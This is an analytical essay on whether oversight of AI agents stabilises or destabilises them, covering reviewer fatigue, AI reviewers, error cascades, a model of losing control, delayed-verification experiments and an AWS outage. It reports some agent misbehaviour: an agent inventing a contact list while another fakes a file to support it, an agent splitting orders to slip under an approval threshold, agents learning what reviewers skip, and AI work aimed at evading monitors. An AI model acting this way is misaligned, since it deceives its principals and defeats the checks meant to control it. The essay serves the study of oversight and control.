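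Lisanne Bainbridge described the problem in *Ironies of Automation* (1983). As Mitchell and colleagues summarise it, the more an automated system can do, the more its operator's skill and awareness of the situation decline, so the operator is least prepared to take over when it matters most. Mitchell and colleagues apply this to AI agents and conclude that "oversight degrades the overseer". They cite studies that link sustained AI use to weaker critical thinking, less vigilance and declining professional skill, and early evidence of reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model.

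Those studies mostly concern people who use AI to do their work, not people who oversee an agent. If automation causes the loss of skill, removing the approval gate would not bring the skill back. A lawyer who carefully reads contracts written by AI still gets more practice than one who never sees them. Skill loss is therefore a good reason not to rely on human reviewers whose own work has been automated, but it does little to show that checking itself does harm.

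Mitchell and colleagues do not want less human oversight either. They want organisations to have reviewers do some of the work without AI, rotate them between tasks, and ask them to record their own judgement before they see the agent's. They also suggest planting known errors to check whether reviewers are still paying attention, as Anthropic did with its testers. They acknowledge that monitoring reviewers is a form of workplace surveillance, and that people may dislike systems designed to make them rely on AI less.

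Automation could also mean that fewer people acquire the skill in the first place. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, argue that junior staff become experts by doing routine work, so firms that automate this work will later run short of people able to check it. They call this the "Missing Junior Loop". The prediction comes from an economic model, and the shortage would take years to appear.

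### Careless approvals as training data

Mitchell and colleagues describe another feedback loop, this one in the agent's training. A tired reviewer might approve a plan because it reads well, and the developer might count the approval as a success. Training on many such approvals would favour confidently worded plans that are easy to skim, whether or not they are sound. The next reviewer would find less to question, approve faster, and supply still worse training data. An agent might also learn which parts of its work people seldom inspect.

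This can happen without anyone intending it if developers reward approval and approval no longer tracks good work. Mitchell and colleagues call it a "potential" loop and do not report a case of it. They propose that organisations check whether agents' style becomes more confident or skimmable as their reviewers show more fatigue, which would be one sign of the loop.

### AI reviewers and shared errors

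The usual remedy for approval fatigue is to let an AI model do the approving. Anthropic ran its automated reviewer, auto mode, on the same dangerous commands it had shown to its 1,053 testers. Auto mode blocked 89% of the commands, and its performance did not decline in longer sessions. Anthropic produced these figures itself and published them to announce the product, but the gap between 89% and 13.6% is too large for modest flaws in the study to explain.

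The main objection is that an AI reviewer may share the errors of the agent it checks. Bisconti and colleagues make this argument about supervisory models in general, and Catalini and colleagues warn that "correlated blind spots" would give organisations false confidence. The size of the problem depends on how much the errors overlap. If two reviewers each miss 17% of dangerous actions independently, about 3% will get past both, but if they miss exactly the same actions, 17% will still get through.

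Anthropic's totals make it possible to work out how far the testers and auto mode missed the same commands.

| | Tester refused the command | Tester approved it |
|---|---|---|
| Auto mode blocked it | 137 | 800 |
| Auto mode allowed it | 6 | 110 |

The testers refused only 6 of the 116 commands that auto mode missed. They would have refused about 16 if their misses had been independent of auto mode's. Adding a human check after auto mode would have raised the share of commands stopped from 89.0% to 89.6%. A person and a language model are built very differently, so the overlap probably arose because some dangerous commands look harmless to any reviewer. If an agent and its reviewer make the same mistakes, that does not by itself show that they do so because they are similar.

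Anthropic's earlier tests, in which one Claude model reviewed the actions of another, hint at a more specific shared error. The reviewer missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone further than its user wanted, though with so few cases the true rate could be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewer identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented. For example, it might treat a request to "clean up" some code as permission to overwrite the project's history. The agent had made much the same misjudgement when it acted. But people misread vague instructions too, and isolating the effect of a shared design would require giving the same cases to a model from another developer, which Anthropic did not do.

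Anthropic does block one way errors could spread. Its reviewer sees the user's messages and the agent's actions but not the agent's explanations, so the agent cannot talk it into a bad decision. The reviewer did worse when Anthropic included the agent's messages and tool results. Without them, however, it cannot always tell whether the agent looked up a detail or made it up.

Bisconti and colleagues recommend varied sources of oversight, with separate authority for each supervisor. Using models from different developers adds variety but does not guarantee a better check, because the reviewer also has to be competent. In Reitich's experiment, Llama became less accurate when given solutions from Mistral, a weaker model from another developer.

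An AI reviewer also does not remove the human overseer completely. If auto mode blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user. The user is then in the situation Bainbridge described. They have had little reason to follow the agent's work for a long stretch, and must now decide how to handle it after it has repeatedly tried to do something risky.

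## The case that too little oversight is the greater danger

Whether oversight does harm depends on what the agents would have done without it. The preceding arguments mostly assume an agent that would have finished its task, or a team that would have become stable, and explain how an overseer can disturb it. Defenders of oversight reply that teams of agents often don't behave so well when left alone. They argue that agents that build on one another's work create harmful feedback loops by themselves, and that an outside check damps these loops.

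### How errors spread among agents

A mistake can grow as it passes along a chain of agents. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025), a report from Australia's Gradient Institute, gives the example of a manufacturer whose forecasting agent misreads "10.5K units" on a chart as 105K. The procurement agent orders materials for 105,000 units, the planning agent rearranges the factory and books overtime, and the logistics agent reserves trucks and warehouses. Only the first agent misreads anything, but the others accept its figure and make commitments based on it that are progressively harder to reverse. Comparing the forecast with past sales would probably have stopped the error at the first step.

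That case is invented, but there is some evidence that later agents rarely repair earlier mistakes. In their 2026 framework, Reid and colleagues cite a study by Barrak of a pipeline with a planner, an executor and a critic. A flawed plan at the first step was the largest predictor of failure, and later agents corrected only a small fraction of the errors they received. One of those agents was a critic, so the study suggests that adding a critic is not enough.

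Errors can also grow through agreement. Language models tend to defer to the people they talk to, and in a team they defer to one another. Each agent that accepts a false claim makes the next more likely to accept it, which is positive feedback. This feedback can start by coincidence, because models often make the same mistakes. Kim and colleagues compared more than 350 models and found that when two were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. In another experiment, a single persuasive adversary in a debate among agents lowered the group's accuracy by 10 to 40 percentage points. According to the 2025 report, false consensus is more likely when no agent is assigned to challenge or verify claims.

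Other failures come from agents with competing goals. The Cooperative AI Foundation's 2025 report on multi-agent risks sorts these into miscoordination, conflict and collusion. Reid and colleagues give the example of a retailer with two agents, one rewarded for keeping products in stock and the other for not tying up cash. The stock agent orders more, the cash agent delays the orders, and the stock agent marks everything "critical". The cash agent then requires the finance chief's approval for any order above $10,000, so the stock agent splits its purchases into orders of $9,999. The retailer alternates between shortages and surpluses. The conflict arose between the two agents without any outside cause, and the approval rule did not end it because the stock agent adapted.

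The best-documented real case comes from the AI Village, a public experiment in which agents from several companies share files and a group chat. In mid-2025, while four agents were organising an event, OpenAI's o3 invented a list of 93 contacts. When o3 asked Claude Sonnet to look up the list, Sonnet created an empty file with a matching name, and the other agents took the file as proof that the list existed. They searched for four days, and each agent spent more than eight hours on the search before a person ended it.

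No overseer was driving this loop, and an intervention stopped it. But people had been watching all along and had repeatedly told the agents that the list did not exist. Observation and mild correction were not enough, perhaps because the file and the agents' stored memories kept reviving the false belief. Using models from different companies had not prevented the loop either.

### A minimum correction strength

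Itkin's debate model can represent this kind of reinforcement if a, the fraction of an error that survives a round of debate without the verifier, is allowed to exceed 1. Itkin keeps a at or below 1, so debate cannot enlarge a shared error. If agents grow more confident in an error because others share it, a is greater than 1, and the error shrinks only if the verifier removes more than the agents add. The correction strength b must therefore be greater than a − 1, but it must also stay below the level at which late corrections cause growing oscillation. For a delay of two rounds, the two limits are as follows.

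| Growth per round without a verifier (a) | Lowest stable b | Highest stable b |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0 | 0.62 |
| 1.1 | 0.10 | 0.59 |
| 1.2 | 0.20 | 0.57 |
| 1.3 | 0.30 | 0.54 |
| 1.4 | 0.40 | 0.52 |
| 1.5 | none | none |

The system is unstable here with either too little verification or too much, and the range of safe verification strengths narrows as the agents reinforce one another more. When that reinforcement reaches a = 1.5, no verification strength keeps the system stable. At the same level of reinforcement, a verifier with no delay would have a safe range from 0.5 to 2.5, so the remedy is to make the verifier faster or the agents less inclined to conform.

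A fast verifier can also damp oscillation that the agents cause themselves. In one of Itkin's examples, a team oscillates without a verifier because its messages arrive two rounds late. Adding a verifier that responds immediately stops the swings from growing once the verifier's strength exceeds 0.39. At a strength of 1, each swing is about 45% smaller than the last. A verifier as late as the messages cannot help at any strength.

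These calculations are about an equation, and errors in a real team cannot grow forever. If *a* is above 1, the team would more likely become firmly convinced of something false, as the agents in the AI Village did.

### Evidence that checks reduce the damage

In the hospital study by Cagan and colleagues, agents harmed their own performance and an outside selector undid the harm, but stopping after the first round would have done the same. The evidence is stronger that automated checks can catch individual dangerous actions, as Anthropic's automated reviewer did.

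Over a longer period, developers seem able to reduce the misbehaviour they have learned to detect. EleutherAI, a non-profit AI research group, used five of Anthropic's model reports to estimate how quickly misbehaviour declined across model generations when the audit stayed the same. The gap between the models' misbehaviour scores and the lowest possible score halved about every four months. But newer audits tended to find more misbehaviour than older audits had found in the same models, so part of the improvement may be specific to what the older audits tested.

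In a set of simulations called GovSim, language models shared a renewable resource such as a fishery. With neutral instructions, they usually exhausted it quickly, although a sustainable strategy was available. Research on human communities, which Reid and colleagues cite alongside GovSim, has found that people can sustain such resources with monitoring, enforceable quotas and penalties that increase with repeated violations. The same arrangements are worth trying with agents, but they may work less well because people also have reputations to protect and can be punished in ways that agents cannot.

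None of these studies includes the most direct test of the claim, which would be to trace an error through a team of language models with and without a verifier.

### EleutherAI's model of falling behind

The same argument applies to AI development as a whole. Developers increasingly use AI systems to build and check the next generation of systems. If the checking falls behind, they may lose the tools they need to catch up. David Johnston of EleutherAI led the development of a mathematical model of this race between building and checking.

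The model divides the AI labour that goes into building new AI into cooperative and uncooperative work. Uncooperative work makes future systems harder to oversee or correct, and tends to produce more work of the same kind. Three quantities matter most:

- u is the uncooperative share of AI labour. It starts at 5%.
- k is leakage, the share of cooperative effort that accidentally produces uncooperative work. The central estimate is 6.2%.
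- f is the share of misbehaviour that developers have both found and fixed. It starts at about 28%.

Human labour also contributes, but the model holds it constant, so it matters less and less as AI labour grows. Suppose that it has become negligible, that both kinds of work reproduce equally well, and that fixing uncooperative work turns it into cooperative work. The uncooperative share then settles where

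u = (1 − f)·[k(1 − u) + u]

The terms in the bracket are the two sources of new uncooperative work: leakage from the cooperative side and copying by the uncooperative side. Fixes intercept a fraction f of both. Solving the equation for different values of f shows how much oversight matters.

| Share of misbehaviour fixed (f) | Uncooperative share in the long run (u) |
|---|---|
| 0% | 100% |
| 10% | 36% |
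| 20% | 20% |
| 30% | 13% |
| 40% | 9% |
| 50% | 6% |

With no fixes at all, uncooperative work takes over completely however small the leakage is, because leakage runs in only one direction.

The model also makes f depend on u. Humans and cooperative AI build up monitoring. Against it stands a stock of ways for misbehaviour to go unnoticed, which grows partly because larger and faster systems are harder to watch, and partly because uncooperative AI works on evasion. With EleutherAI's central estimates, the share of misbehaviour that monitoring covers tends towards roughly

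(1 − u)/(2 + u)

Monitoring coverage is 50% when no work is uncooperative, 33% when a quarter is, and 20% when half is. Developers fix a little over half of what monitoring covers, so more uncooperative work leads to less coverage, fewer fixes and still more uncooperative work. If all the AI labour became uncooperative, none of it would build monitoring, so nothing in the model would restore control.

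At the central estimates, the loop stops well short of that point. The uncooperative share settles at about 25%, somewhat higher than the simplified equations give, because some fixes discard work instead of redirecting it. EleutherAI treats anything above 10% as high risk. Tripling the monitoring effort would bring the share below 10%. Fixing known problems at about six times the current rate would too, but even an extremely high rate would leave the share at about 8%, because developers can fix only what they have found. But if uncooperative work reproduced itself just 4% better than cooperative work, it would eventually take over completely.

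This sensitivity matters because the inputs are poorly known. Johnston writes that the most important ones, including leakage, reproduction and the balance between evasion and monitoring, rest only on weak proxies and broad theoretical arguments, and that better evidence could easily overturn them. The model also treats all observed misbehaviour as self-reproducing, though most misbehaviour today is not. If only a tenth were, the uncooperative share would end up at about 1.5%. When EleutherAI sampled the uncertain inputs across wide ranges, 35% of the simulated futures stayed below the 10% line. Johnston puts little weight on the outputs as predictions, and they are better read as an account of how control could be lost for good.

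The model shows how much oversight helps when it works. It provides little evidence about whether oversight does harm, because it assumes that corrections never fall on cooperative work by mistake and leaves out the fixed delays that cause oscillation in Itkin's models.

### Matching oversight to risk and reversibility

Few defenders of oversight want a person to approve everything. In May 2026, AI developers, academics and government institutes met in Singapore to agree on research priorities and compare ways of managing agents. Their guidance recommends human decisions at chosen points, depending on how risky, sensitive and reversible the action is, because people cannot approve every step of a long task. At other points, people can monitor work in progress, review it in batches or use AI to help them check it. The guidance also recommends giving more autonomy to agents that perform reliably.

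Singapore's framework for agents lists four occasions for human approval: high-stakes decisions, irreversible actions, unusual behaviour, and limits the user has set. At the insurer, an agent could ask a customer for a missing receipt without approval, and staff could review small refunds in batches, but a large transfer to a new bank account would need a person's approval first.

The guidance also calls for ways to slow, pause or stop an agent that the agent cannot tamper with, and to undo its actions where possible. One reason is that errors can spread among agents before a person has time to read about them. Automatic limits, such as a cap on how many payments an agent can make in an hour, can act sooner.

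Reid and colleagues add a limit on each reviewer's load. The organisation tracks how long requests wait, how fast reviewers answer and how many planted errors they catch. If the load is too high, the organisation slows the process down, pauses less important agents or adds reviewers. This directly addresses approval fatigue, since the reviewer no longer has to fit 180 requests into an hour meant for 20. But if some agents keep working while others wait for approval, the approval may arrive after the situation has changed.

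This approach is based more on expert agreement and early industry practice than on experiments. It also relies on AI systems for much of the routine checking, and the Singapore participants acknowledge that nobody can yet reliably verify that an AI overseer is doing what it should.

### Replies to the arguments against oversight

Defenders of oversight can point out that the clearest demonstrations of instability come from simplified models, which is a fair reason not to apply their thresholds directly to language models. But EleutherAI's model is also simplified, and its inputs are harder to measure, so anyone who dismisses the instability models as too abstract should also hesitate to rely on EleutherAI's.

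Defenders of oversight can also argue that a badly tuned overseer should be retuned rather than removed. Itkin's results support this, because a little verification made the team more accurate and quicker to recover, and trouble began only at much higher strengths. In the experiments by Vasudev and colleagues, however, none of the adjustments to the critic reliably removed the harm. Until the designer can find a setting that works, it may be better to switch that particular intervention off.

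The most persuasive reply is that some failures cost far more than others. Suppose each correct proposal that the insurer's verifier spoils costs £40 in staff time, and a fraudulent transfer loses £20,000 for good. Preventing one such transfer saves as much as 500 spoiled proposals cost. A verifier that lowers the success rate by several percentage points could still be well worth having.

This reply justifies checking actions that could do irreversible harm, provided the checks catch a useful share of them, but it does not justify checking everything. Approving trivial actions uses up the attention a reviewer needs for the £20,000 transfer, and an overseer can itself cause irreversible harm, for example by halting an agent halfway through an urgent repair.

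### What remains in dispute

The two sides agree on several points. Itkin does not argue for removing verifiers, and Mitchell and colleagues want human overseers to keep their skills so that they can continue to oversee. Defenders of oversight accept that reviewers tire and that too many requests can make a gate useless. Both sides would reserve human judgement for the actions that matter most, and both have reason to want faster corrections.

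They disagree on three questions, one of which is whether real verification loops oscillate. Itkin's critical strength may rarely matter in practice if language models detect and ignore outdated corrections, but it could matter a great deal if they act on every correction they receive.

Another question is whether oversight has already destabilised a real system. A convincing case would have to show that the overseer's interventions caused the instability, rather than interactions among the agents it was monitoring. These causes are hard to separate even in a well-studied episode such as the 2010 flash crash in US share prices.

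The last question is whether more frequent checks help. Defenders of oversight expect them to, because an error caught early has had less time to spread. The delay argument implies that frequent checks can do harm if the overseer checks again before its last correction has taken effect and corrects the same error twice.

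## Do verification loops among language models oscillate?

Itkin tested delayed verification on language models. The answers oscillated around the truth almost every time when a program outside the models computed the corrections, but the results were inconclusive about whether delay made answers less steady when a language model did the verifying. Other researchers have recorded many answers that flip back and forth, but mostly in loops where the correction arrives immediately.

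### Eight numeric questions and an outside controller

In the first experiment, agents debated eight questions with numerical answers. Each round, a program calculated a suggested estimate by subtracting half of an agent's error from its current estimate. The error was either the current one or the one from five rounds earlier. The agent saw this suggestion alongside the other agents' estimates, and its prompt told it to follow both and use no outside knowledge.

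In Itkin's model, the critical correction strength is 2 with no delay and about 0.285 with a delay of five rounds. A strength of 0.5 should therefore be stable without delay and unstable with the five-round delay. Itkin ran each question three times with each of six models, and counted a run as overshooting if the average estimate was clearly too high at one point and clearly too low at another.

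| Model | Runs that overshot, no delay | Runs that overshot, five-round delay |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-35B | 0% | 96% |
| Qwen3-14B | 0% | 100% |
| Mistral-7B | 0% | 100% |
| Phi-4 | 4% | 96% |
| Gemma-4-12B | 0% | 100% |
| Mistral-Nemo-12B | 0% | 58% |

The difference is very large, but the design made it likely. An agent that copied every suggestion would follow the rule x(t+1) = x(t) − 0.5·x(t−5), which produces the same pattern of overshoot whether or not a language model carries it out. Starting from an error of 1, it would reach −2.25 after seven rounds and 4.6 after seventeen. Without the delay, its error would halve every round and never cross zero.

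The experiment shows that language models will pass on a delayed correction when told to. Mistral-Nemo's lower figure suggests that some do so less faithfully than others. But the prompt ruled out using outside knowledge, which an agent would need to notice that a suggestion was leading it away from the truth. Ordinary verification also differs because the verifier has to find the right answer, it does not subtract a fixed share of the error, and the agents can disagree with it.

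Each run had only 22 recorded states, enough for about one full swing but too few to tell whether the swings would have died out. Itkin had planned to compare only runs in which the estimates moved appreciably, but Qwen3-14B and Mistral-7B had no such runs when there was no delay, so the comparison of all runs is exploratory. Itkin did not save the models' raw responses, and the records conflict on whether one or three faulty agents took part.

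### The first factual study and its indexing error

Itkin's June paper also described debates on factual questions, with a language model as the verifier. In one set, three agents faced a majority that held a wrong answer, on 30 questions that the model, Qwen3.6-35B, tended to get wrong. With a moderate verifier that had the relevant Wikipedia passage, about 80% of debates reached the correct answer. With a verifier that made agents adopt its corrections in full, about 40% did. With a critic that objected without evidence, none did, and the majority answer in those debates changed in 91% of rounds.

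Those figures suggest that forceful correction can do harm, and that a critic without evidence can keep a debate flipping between answers. They are weaker evidence about the effect of delay. In a further 360 debates with delays labelled 0, 1 and 6, variability did not grow with the delay. It was present even when the verifier answered at once, and it vanished when Itkin removed the wrong majority. Itkin concluded in June that factual debates were stable under delay.

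A programming error made the delays in the numeric experiment one round shorter than their labels. The program counted the delay back from the round being produced, t, although the latest answers available were from round t−1. A label of 6 therefore meant a delay of five rounds, and a label of 1 meant no delay. In the factual study, a related fault allowed different labels to stand for the same delay. The numeric comparison still holds, because a strength of 0.5 is below the limit at one corrected delay and above it at the other. Itkin now calls the factual comparison inconclusive because of this fault, the small, selected set of questions, and departures from the planned controls.

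Itkin had also tried to detect the equation's dynamics in the debate logs. The method treated the labels as true delays and classed debates stuck at a large constant error as unstable, although these are stable in the strict sense. Itkin has withdrawn that interpretation.

### The September study of 400 questions

In September 2026, Itkin ran a much larger study, with 200 questions each from PsiloQA and TruthfulQA. Three agents debated with four fixed peers that always gave wrong answers. The same model, a version of Qwen 3.8, acted as the verifier and worked from a short piece of evidence. For TruthfulQA, the evidence included the reference answer, so the verifier only had to pass it on.

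Itkin ran each question twice, once with immediate verification and once with verification delayed by five rounds. Every run had 47 rounds after the initial answers. The 800 runs took 226,800 requests to the model, and this time Itkin saved every response.

Itkin measured variability as the standard deviation, across the last 24 rounds, of the share of the three agents that were wrong. A team that had settled on an answer, right or wrong, would score zero. A team in which one agent switched between right and wrong every round would score about 0.17, and one in which all three switched together would score 0.5.

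Agents declined to answer 26,733 times, which complicated the measurement because an abstention is neither right nor wrong. Itkin therefore calculated the lowest and highest variability each run could have had if each unscored answer were counted as right or wrong. The average effect of the delay was then between −0.211 and +0.213 on PsiloQA, and between −0.142 and +0.134 on TruthfulQA, so the delay could have made the teams much less steady, much steadier, or neither.

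A larger sample would not narrow these bounds if agents kept abstaining at the same rate, because the bounds come from missing values. We also cannot drop the incomplete runs. Only 3 PsiloQA questions and 15 TruthfulQA questions had no gaps at either delay, and agents were probably most confident on those questions.

Itkin narrowed the bounds somewhat by having an AI assistant review 3,604 distinct answers that the automatic scoring had left unresolved. The bounds on TruthfulQA were originally about three times as wide. The review was not fully blind, because the assistant had already seen the overall results.

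Itkin later added a clearer measure, which treats abstention as a separate outcome and tracks how much the share of agents giving a wrong answer fluctuates. The delay raised this fluctuation by 0.003 on PsiloQA and 0.002 on TruthfulQA, and both 95% confidence intervals include zero. Their upper ends, 0.013 and 0.009, are less than a tenth of what one constantly switching agent would produce, so a large increase in this kind of switching looks unlikely in these debates. However, the measure would not detect a team that alternated between the right answer and no answer, and Itkin does not treat the result as proof of stability.

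The only clear difference was on TruthfulQA, where agents abstained in 11.6% of cases under delay instead of 12.8%, a fall of 1.22 percentage points (95% confidence interval 0.55 to 1.91). The share of correct answers fell by 0.33 points under one version of the scoring and rose by 0.97 under the other, but neither change is distinguishable from zero.

Even a precise finding of no effect would have been hard to interpret. Itkin did not measure how strongly the agents responded to the verifier, and the team should stay steady if that response is below the critical strength. Itkin also did no runs without a verifier. Similar results at both delays could mean that the verifier had little influence at either, since four peers repeated the wrong answer in every round.

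### What changed between June and September

The paper's June title asserted that delayed verification destabilises belief. The September title refers only to the stability of a consensus model and the placement of correctors. Itkin kept the formula for the critical strength but changed most of the conclusions about language models.

| June 2026 | September 2026 |
|---|---|
| Five models confirm a prediction fixed in advance | An exploratory comparison shows that models pass on a correction from outside code |
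| Numeric debates show the mark of a lasting cycle | Runs this short cannot show whether the swings last |
| Factual debates do not oscillate because an answer cannot overshoot the truth | The argument fails if something keeps pushing agents towards error |
| Deployed agents are, if anything, more stable than the equation | The experiments do not establish this |
| A cautious verifier is stable only if it is also fast | A strength of 1.5 is also stable without delay |

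The corrections remove both Itkin's evidence that ordinary verification oscillates and the June reassurance that factual checking is safe from oscillation.

### Corrections that undo one another

The largest relevant data set outside Itkin's work comes from *Does Fixing Break Security?* (Agyekum and Santos, 2026), which studied language models that write configuration files for cloud services. A program checked each file for insecure settings and returned its findings to the model, which had up to five attempts to repair the file.

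Agyekum and Santos report that in 28.5% of 5,968 runs, some check alternated, for instance by passing, failing and then passing again. Any such alternation includes a change from pass to fail, so this figure is hard to reconcile with their finding that a check changed from pass to fail between consecutive attempts in only 13.8% of runs, or 3.3% when they excluded ambiguous cases. They may have used different rules for these counts. A safer figure is that in 967 of 2,639 cases where a passing check began to fail, it later passed again, usually at the next attempt.

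Delay did not cause this, because the checker responded to the current file. In 79% of the steps where a check began to fail, the model had added, removed or replaced whole blocks of the configuration, which could cause settings to be lost. One repair undid another because the settings were connected. The average share of checks passed still rose from 73% to 83%, but the files still under repair at the end were not the same set as at the start.

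More specific feedback seems to reduce oscillation. Wu and colleagues' method cut it from 14.5% of tasks to 3.6%. They also tested three established methods that give more structured feedback than a bare request to reconsider, and these oscillated on between 8.4% and 11.2% of tasks. When they removed the component of their own method that decides when to stop, its rate rose to 10.3%.

Many loops between a worker and a critic settle. In an example from *Self-Refining Topology Optimization via an LLM-Based Multi-Agent Framework* (2026), a reviewer agent's suggested fix introduced a new error into a program, and the next round removed that error. In *When Does Critique Improve AI-Assisted Theoretical Physics?* (2026), one model's average score rose from 67.3 to 80.7 over repeated rounds with a critic.

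Some loops never end simply because nothing limits how often they repeat. *When Agents Do Not Stop* (2026) reports that an automated search of the source code of 6,549 agent projects found 74 potential endless loops in 47 of them. In one project, the program keeps asking a model for a plan until it can read the reply, with no limit on attempts. A failed validation can restart a loop in the same way. Such a loop wastes money, but it doesn't oscillate, because the system repeats a step instead of swinging past a resting state.

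### Flipping without a feedback cycle

An answer can also change back and forth by chance. Suppose that in each round a model corrects 30% of its wrong answers and changes 10% of its right ones to wrong ones, at random. Its accuracy rises steadily to 75% and stays there, but in each later round 7.5% of all answers still change from right to wrong, and as many change from wrong to right.

Yang, Zhang and colleagues, in *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction*, derive a curve of this shape. If A₀ is the initial accuracy and U is the ceiling, accuracy after t rounds is

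U − αᵗ·(U − A₀)

In the example, U is 0.75 and α, the share of the remaining gap that each round leaves, is 0.6. Liu and Meng's *Self-Correction as Feedback Control* makes the same comparison of rescue and spoiling rates as Reitich to decide when to stop. Their rule also gives 75% in the example.

Individual answers may flip between rounds even when their average changes smoothly, and this flipping does not show that there is a feedback cycle. Accuracy can also reverse between rounds without one. *Detection Without Correction* (Nilayam, Ramanna and Tumbade, 2026) explains such reversals by a model's decisions about whether to trust the text it receives and what to write if it does not. If delay causes an oscillation, the swings should take longer as the delay increases, unlike in chance flipping.

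Researchers studying debate between models have started to separate these causes. *Not All Flips Are Conformity* (2026) compares agents that reconsider only their own answers with agents that also see their peers' answers, with or without the reasoning. The flip rate in the first group shows how much flipping comes from being asked again. *Epistemic Gain, Aleatoric Cost* (2026) reports that after the first round of debate, stronger models switch between right and wrong answers less often than weaker ones.

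Recent models may rarely change their answers when they debate. *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?* (Qian, 2026) reports on debates in which groups of two or three models discussed 50 questions of political and social opinion, sometimes with instructions to challenge one another. In the two-member debates, a model switched its chosen option in only about 4% to 5% of turns. Across all the debates, a model's last choice matched its first in 92% to 97% of comparisons.

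If agents responded this weakly to a verifier, its correction strength would be far too low to cause oscillation. But Qian's debaters had no evidence to offer and the questions had no correct answers, so a verifier that could cite a source might have more effect. The few changes were also closer to all-or-nothing than to the proportional response in Itkin's equation. When a model strongly agreed with a peer that had just mildly disagreed with it, it switched options every time in two of the three kinds of group, and 55% of the time in the third. Models that mildly disagreed in reply almost never switched.

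### Delayed feedback in simulated supply chains

The best evidence that language models over-correct under delay comes from a different task, the beer game. In this management exercise, a retailer, a wholesaler, a distributor and a factory each order stock that takes time to arrive. A player who runs low may order more, then order again before the first delivery comes. The resulting swings in orders grow from the retailer to the factory, a pattern known as the bullwhip effect.

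Language models produce these swings too. *Dynamics of Cognitive Heterogeneity* (2026) found the bullwhip effect in teams of identical agents, although their orders varied much less than those of human teams. *How LLM Ordering Agents Respond to Imperfect Typhoon Warnings* (2026) traces part of the effect to agents undercounting the goods already on their way, a mistake also common in people.

In *MANGO Arena* (2026), a typical retailer agent placed orders of 0, 18, 18, 18, 12, 0, 0, 24, 24, 0, 12 and 0. The variance of the agents' orders was 7 to 25 times that of customer demand. With a simple scripted ordering rule, the ratio was still 6 to 7, so some of the amplification comes from the supply chain itself. The agents' explanations suggest that they kept track of incoming stock but reacted to it in bursts.

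An ordering agent, like a delayed verifier, has to choose a correction while earlier ones are still taking effect. These results make it plausible that a language model acting as a verifier would correct the same error twice. However, none of the agents was checking another's claims, which is a different task from managing stock. A single dramatic sequence of orders is also weak evidence, because results can differ between runs under the same conditions, as *Reliability and Effectiveness of Autonomous AI Agents in Supply Chain Management* (2026) emphasises.

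Few experiments vary the delay itself, and neither of the two described here included a verifier. In *Cooperation Breakdown in LLM Agents Under Communication Delays* (Nishimoto, Asatani and Sakata, 2026), agents played a game in which each could cooperate with the other or exploit it. As the delay grew, agents began to exploit slower responses without being told to. At very long delays, the cycles of exploitation became less common and cooperation recovered. In Itkin's verification model, by contrast, a longer delay never makes the system safer. In *CommCP* (2026), where agents explore a scene together, message delays slowed early progress but barely changed the final success rate.

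### An experiment that could settle the question

A better test would combine the numeric questions from Itkin's first experiment with the real verifier from the second. The verifier would look up evidence and write ordinary corrections, which the agents could reject. Numeric answers can be too high or too low, so researchers could see any overshooting. Unsure agents could give a best guess and a confidence level, and the researchers would decide before the experiment how to count any agents that still refused to answer.

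They would first need to measure correction strength by sending agents a single correction and recording how much of the error the agents remove. They could then vary the strength by making the wording milder or firmer. If agents followed Itkin's equation and debate did little to reduce their shared error, the results should look like this.

| Measured strength | No delay | 1 round | 2 rounds | 5 rounds |
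|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | settles | settles | settles | settles |
| 0.4 | settles | settles | settles | keeps swinging |
| 0.8 | settles | settles | keeps swinging | keeps swinging |

This pattern would be unlikely to arise by chance, especially if the swings also lasted about 10 rounds at a delay of two rounds and about 22 at a delay of five. The runs would have to be long enough to show several swings. At a delay of five, the 24 rounds that Itkin analysed in September would cover barely one swing, while 110 rounds would cover five. Testing the twelve conditions in the table and a thirteenth without a verifier on 50 questions would take fewer than twice as many requests as the September study.

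The condition without a verifier matters most for identifying the cause of any swings. If the answers swing just as much without one, the cause lies in the agents' exchanges or in random re-answering. Another useful comparison would give some verifiers a record of the corrections they have already sent. *Rapid Fixes, Gradual Failures* describes a similar comparison, in which models repairing their own programs see either the latest critique alone or the full history of revisions. If the record stopped the swings, that would be good evidence that double correction had caused them, and the record would also be a remedy that is easy to implement.

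If the answers settled in every condition, even though the agents clearly responded to the verifier, Itkin's critical strength would still be correct for the equation, but the equation would not describe language models.

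## Has oversight destabilised systems in operation?

Oversight has destabilised at least one large computer system and probably worsened a stock-market fall, but there seems to be no well-documented public case of it destabilising a team of AI agents. Cloud-computing companies and stock exchanges have used automatic overseers for much longer than anyone has run such teams. Their records show what evidence is needed to attribute a failure to the overseer rather than to the problem it was responding to.

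### Health checks in the Amazon outage of October 2025

Amazon Web Services (AWS) rents out computing power that many companies use to run their websites and apps. Late on 19 October 2025, a fault in its Northern Virginia data centres started an outage that lasted more than 14 hours. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* describes the sequence of events.

The fault was in software that maintains the network addresses of a database called DynamoDB. One program writes plans for where to send traffic, and three copies of another program carry them out. Each copy checks once, before it starts, that its plan is newer than the one in force. That night one copy was badly delayed. By the time it applied its plan, another copy had applied a much newer one, which the old plan overwrote. A clean-up routine then deleted the old plan because of its age, which left the database with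 no addresses. The check failed to prevent the fault because its result was out of date when the program acted on it, but it did not cause the fault.

Several hours later, a different oversight mechanism, a health checker, caused harm. It tests the machines that distribute traffic among servers and removes any that fail. Engineers had restored the database by 2:25 a.m., but a backlog delayed network settings for new servers. The health checker brought some of these servers into use too early, so healthy machines began to fail their checks. It removed them, then put them back when they passed the next check.

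This switching increased the load on the health checker and slowed it down. The delays triggered an automatic failover, which took whole groups of machines out of service. Customers' connections failed where too few machines remained. At 9:36 a.m. engineers turned off the automatic failover, the healthy machines returned to service, and the connection errors stopped.

That last step is good evidence about the cause, because the errors ended while the original problem was still present. Network settings did not reach new servers at normal speed until about 10:36, although the backlog may already have been shrinking. The health checker and the failover amplified the outage but did not start it. From 7:04 a.m., failed checks also caused AWS's Lambda service to shut down servers at a time when it could not easily launch new ones.

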